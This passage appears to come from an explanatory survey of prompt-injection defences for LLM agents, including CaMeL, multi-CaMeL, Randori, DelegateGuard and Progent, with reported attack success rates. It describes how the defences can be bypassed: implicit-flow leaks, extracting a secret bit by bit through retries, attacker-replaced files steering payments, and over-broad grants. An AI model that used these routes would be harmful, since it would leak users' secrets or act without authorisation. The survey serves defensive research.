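Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this in multi-CaMeL by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and tool results. The instruction may not depend on anything a tool returned. The tool results keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planner can't read them. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, which suggests that the benchmark's fixed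 attacks are too weak to test current models. The example with Julie is therefore better evidence that the fix is needed.

Information can also leak through gaps in the tracking. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a flag set to "rich" and clears it if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag and reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, and an attacker could use the retries to extract a secret one bit at a time.

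Randori is an agent written in a new programming language whose information-flow tracking has a computer-checked proof of correctness. With tracking on and GPT-5.2 as the model, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results are good but cover only 16 tasks in one environment, and the completion rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

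Randori completes more tasks partly because its plan can endorse particular untrusted data before using it. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Both successful attacks also depended on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The tracking worked as designed, but the user's request allowed the file's contents to determine the payment.

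### Who writes the grant?

All these systems enforce a grant, a plan or a policy that somebody has to get right. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to DelegateGuard's grants as a "convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the 15 that tried to act after a cancellation, but allowed the rest because the grant permitted them. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to send, made it refuse every ordinary task. A company would soon notice that kind of mistake, but might not notice an unnecessary destination until someone used it.

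Users often give authority to a document without saying how much. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of the 41 defences it reviewed can't handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a configuration file. These defences let the agent follow only the user's own words, so they block legitimate instructions along with malicious ones.

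One answer is to write templates for common tasks. DelegateGuard's prototype does this, and with correct templates none of the 45 attacks succeeded. But the same researchers wrote both the templates and the tests, for five workflows they already knew. The result shows that correct grants were enough to stop those attacks, but not that an ordinary company would write correct grants. Templates are also more useful for tasks that recur in the same form, such as summarising a contract, than for new kinds of requests from employees.

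Another option is to ask the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues want either the user or a company rule to confirm any new outside destination before it enters a grant, but they haven't tested how well people would do this. Participants in the experiment on permission prompts often approved actions they should have refused. People may answer more carefully if they are asked once about a new destination, before the agent has read anything hostile, than if they get dozens of prompts during the work.

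A model can also write the policy. *CapLite* (2026) describes how one such system, Progent, generates rules from the user's request, checks every tool call against them and updates them after each successful call. In *AutoDojo*, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, much less than CaMeL did. Updating the rules makes them more flexible, but if the model that updates them also reads what the tools return, a hostile email might influence the new rules. *CapLite* itself presents a defence for small models that does not use model-written security rules.

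CaMeL and Randori also rely on a model to interpret the request, but the model writes the plan before it sees any outside data, so a stranger can't influence the plan. The model can still misunderstand the user. Garby and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't prevent a careless planner from endorsing too much, though the harness can restrict what it endorses. El Helou and colleagues' matcher, which also worked from the user's original words, often refused tools that the harder tasks needed. Newer models probably do better, but none of these results shows that a model can reliably turn a vague request into the right permissions.

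Labels can make the grant easier to write, because the employee doesn't have to decide in advance which recipients are honest. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer everyone who wrote this morning, including the stranger. Mail servers can often verify a sender's address, so the harness could allow replies to those addresses without trusting the emails' contents. If the company's contracts carry correct lists of readers, the assistant can answer the stranger's invoice question but can't send him anything based on a contract he isn't allowed to read.

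Somebody still has to label the contracts with who may read them. Costa and colleagues suggest labelling an email as readable by its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. Files often have no similar list of people. A company could assume that no outsider may read an unlabelled file, which would keep its contracts from the stranger. But the assistant would then also refuse to send a customer her own contract until somebody added her to its readers.
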